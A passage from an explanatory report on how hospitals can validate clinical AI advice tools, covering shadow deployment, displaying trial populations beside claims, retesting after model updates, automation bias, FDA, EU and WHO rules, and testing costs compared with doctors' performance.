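Before staff see any of the tool's answers, the hospital can run it on their real questions and have clinicians review the results. The FDA's discussion paper lists this method, known as shadow deployment, among its options for confirming test results. Shadow deployment catches problems that a prepared test misses, such as questions that leave out the patient's age.

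Once the tool is in use, the simplest safeguard is to show the population studied beside each claim. For the 84-year-old with an eGFR of 35, an answer might look like this:

- **Claim:** atorvastatin reduced cardiovascular events by 30%.
- **Studied in:** people aged 70 and over, average age 74.7, without moderate or severe kidney disease.
- **This patient:** older than most participants, and outside the trial's limit for kidney function.

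The second line should come from the trial's registry entry or protocol, not from the model's memory. Otherwise a model that fails to recall the kidney exclusion will also leave it out of the display. The FDA's guidance describes similar software that ranks cancer drugs using a database of studies. It identifies the studies, summarises the strength of each and shows which most closely match the patient's diagnosis and demographics.

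Links to sources help if they lead to the relevant passage. Few doctors have time to search a protocol, but they could check the exclusion criteria in seconds if a link led straight to them. The agency also recommends giving the date or version of a guideline, which would help doctors spot outdated advice.

Tools can also defer difficult questions to a clinician, but this works only if they give the clinician useful information. "Consult a specialist" is of little help to a specialist. A more useful answer is "no trial has included patients like this, so the decision depends on frailty and life expectancy", because it gives a reason for caution and something to assess. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the agency doesn't consider advice to act any less directive because it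 ends with "talk to your doctor".

Human review is an imperfect safeguard because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The guidance describes two forms of it, following wrong advice and failing to do something because the software didn't prompt it. The second is the greater danger when an answer omits a patient's kidney disease. But the Kenyan clinical officers in the trial of AI Consult often ignored good advice, so a hospital has to watch for too much trust and too little trust.

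The hospital should also retest the tool whenever the vendor changes the model, the instructions or the search. McNemar's test can also compare the old and new versions. Suppose the new version corrects 25 of the old one's mistakes and makes 15 new ones. The net gain of 10 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), but clinicians should read all 15 new mistakes. If 12 of them concern pregnancy, the update may have made the tool worse for pregnant women even though its overall score rose.

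Vendors don't always announce changes to their models, so the contract should require notice and, if possible, let the hospital stay on a fixed version until it has finished testing the new one. The answer key also needs updating. In early 2026, "not known" was the right answer on statins for healthy people over 75, but since the STAREE trial, a test that still used that key would score a better answer as wrong.

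### What the rules require

In the United States, software for health professionals is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance recommends that developers meet this criterion by describing the data behind the software in enough detail for doctors to judge whether it represents their patients, including by relevant subgroup, sex and ethnicity. It also recommends describing validation results, including any "sub-populations with untested or highly variable algorithm performance".

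The recommendation comes close to asking for evidence about subgroups, but it doesn't require any. The guidance isn't binding, and a developer may meet the criterion in another way. A company could also follow the recommendation by stating that it has never tested its tool on questions about people over 75, which would at least warn doctors. Describing the underlying data may be harder for a product built on a language model, because most model developers keep the training text secret.

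This exemption doesn't cover software for patients or software for urgent decisions, when a doctor has no time to check the reasoning. Some of these products may still avoid full regulation under other FDA policies.

The agency's discussion paper goes further and, according to Innolitics, proposes testing ten areas. These include calibration, repeated and reworded questions, doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, knowledge of special populations, and performance in subgroups. In Innolitics' summary, the subgroup tests cover demographics, dialects, accents and literacy. A tool could pass all the subgroup tests and still apply a trial's results to patients the trial excluded, so the questions about special populations matter more here.

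None of this is policy yet. The agency says on its website that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by Covington, another law firm, suggests that formal policy could be months or years away and notes that the discussion paper doesn't settle which AI functions count as devices. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

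According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This could be bad for small groups of patients, because monitoring works quickly only for common kinds of patient. If a hospital's staff ask 2,000 questions a month and 2% concern pregnancy, it would take more than seven months to collect the 300 answers needed to rule out a harmful error rate above 1%. For rare groups, testing before use is faster and safer.

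The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement to test a model for particular groups of patients. As passed in 2024, it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. Where applicable, the test data must also have suitable statistical properties for those groups. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have delayed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the law firm Cooley.

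World Health Organization guidance for governments from 2024 recommends independent audits of widely used large multi-modal models after their release. Large multi-modal models include many current language models. The published results should include separate figures by, for example, age, race or disability. The guidance has no legal force of its own.

None of these documents appears to require a developer to show that its tool can correctly identify which patients a trial covered. A hospital that wants this evidence will have to ask for it in the contract or produce it itself.

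### Cost, and the comparison with doctors

Most of the cost of testing is clinicians' time. If two clinicians each spend half an hour on every pair, 300 pairs take 300 hours before marking begins. Marking takes longer if the tool writes paragraphs, although another model can do most of it if clinicians check a sample. Running the questions should cost little by comparison. Few small hospitals could afford this for every patient group, which is a good reason to share the work or make vendors pay for an independent test.

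Doctors misremember evidence too, and in the experiment by Wu and colleagues many of the AI systems wrote better management plans than doctors did. Rejecting a tool because it is imperfect could therefore leave patients with worse care. The FDA acknowledges this problem in its paper and, according to Innolitics, suggests comparing a tool's open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice".

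A hospital can best compare the tool with its current practice by having some of its doctors answer a sample of the same question pairs, first from memory and then with their usual references. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Suppose the doctors, with their references, get 60% of the general questions and 50% of the subgroup questions right, while the tool gets 85% and 65%. The tool has the wider gap but is still the better source for the subgroup. A wide gap shows where a tool needs improvement, but a hospital choosing between the tool and its current practice should look first at accuracy for the patients concerned.

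The hospital should also test doctors who have the tool against doctors who have only their usual references, because doctors working from memory are the wrong standard for many decisions. A doctor who is unsure about an 84-year-old with kidney disease can look up the trial or ask a kidney specialist, and a confident answer from a tool may discourage both.

A tool's mistakes may do more damage than the average doctor's, even if both make the same number. Different doctors forget different things, so a colleague or pharmacist may notice a mistake. If a hospital's whole staff uses one model that omits an exclusion, they may all get the same wrong answer about the same kind of patient, and the colleagues who would normally catch the mistake may miss it too.
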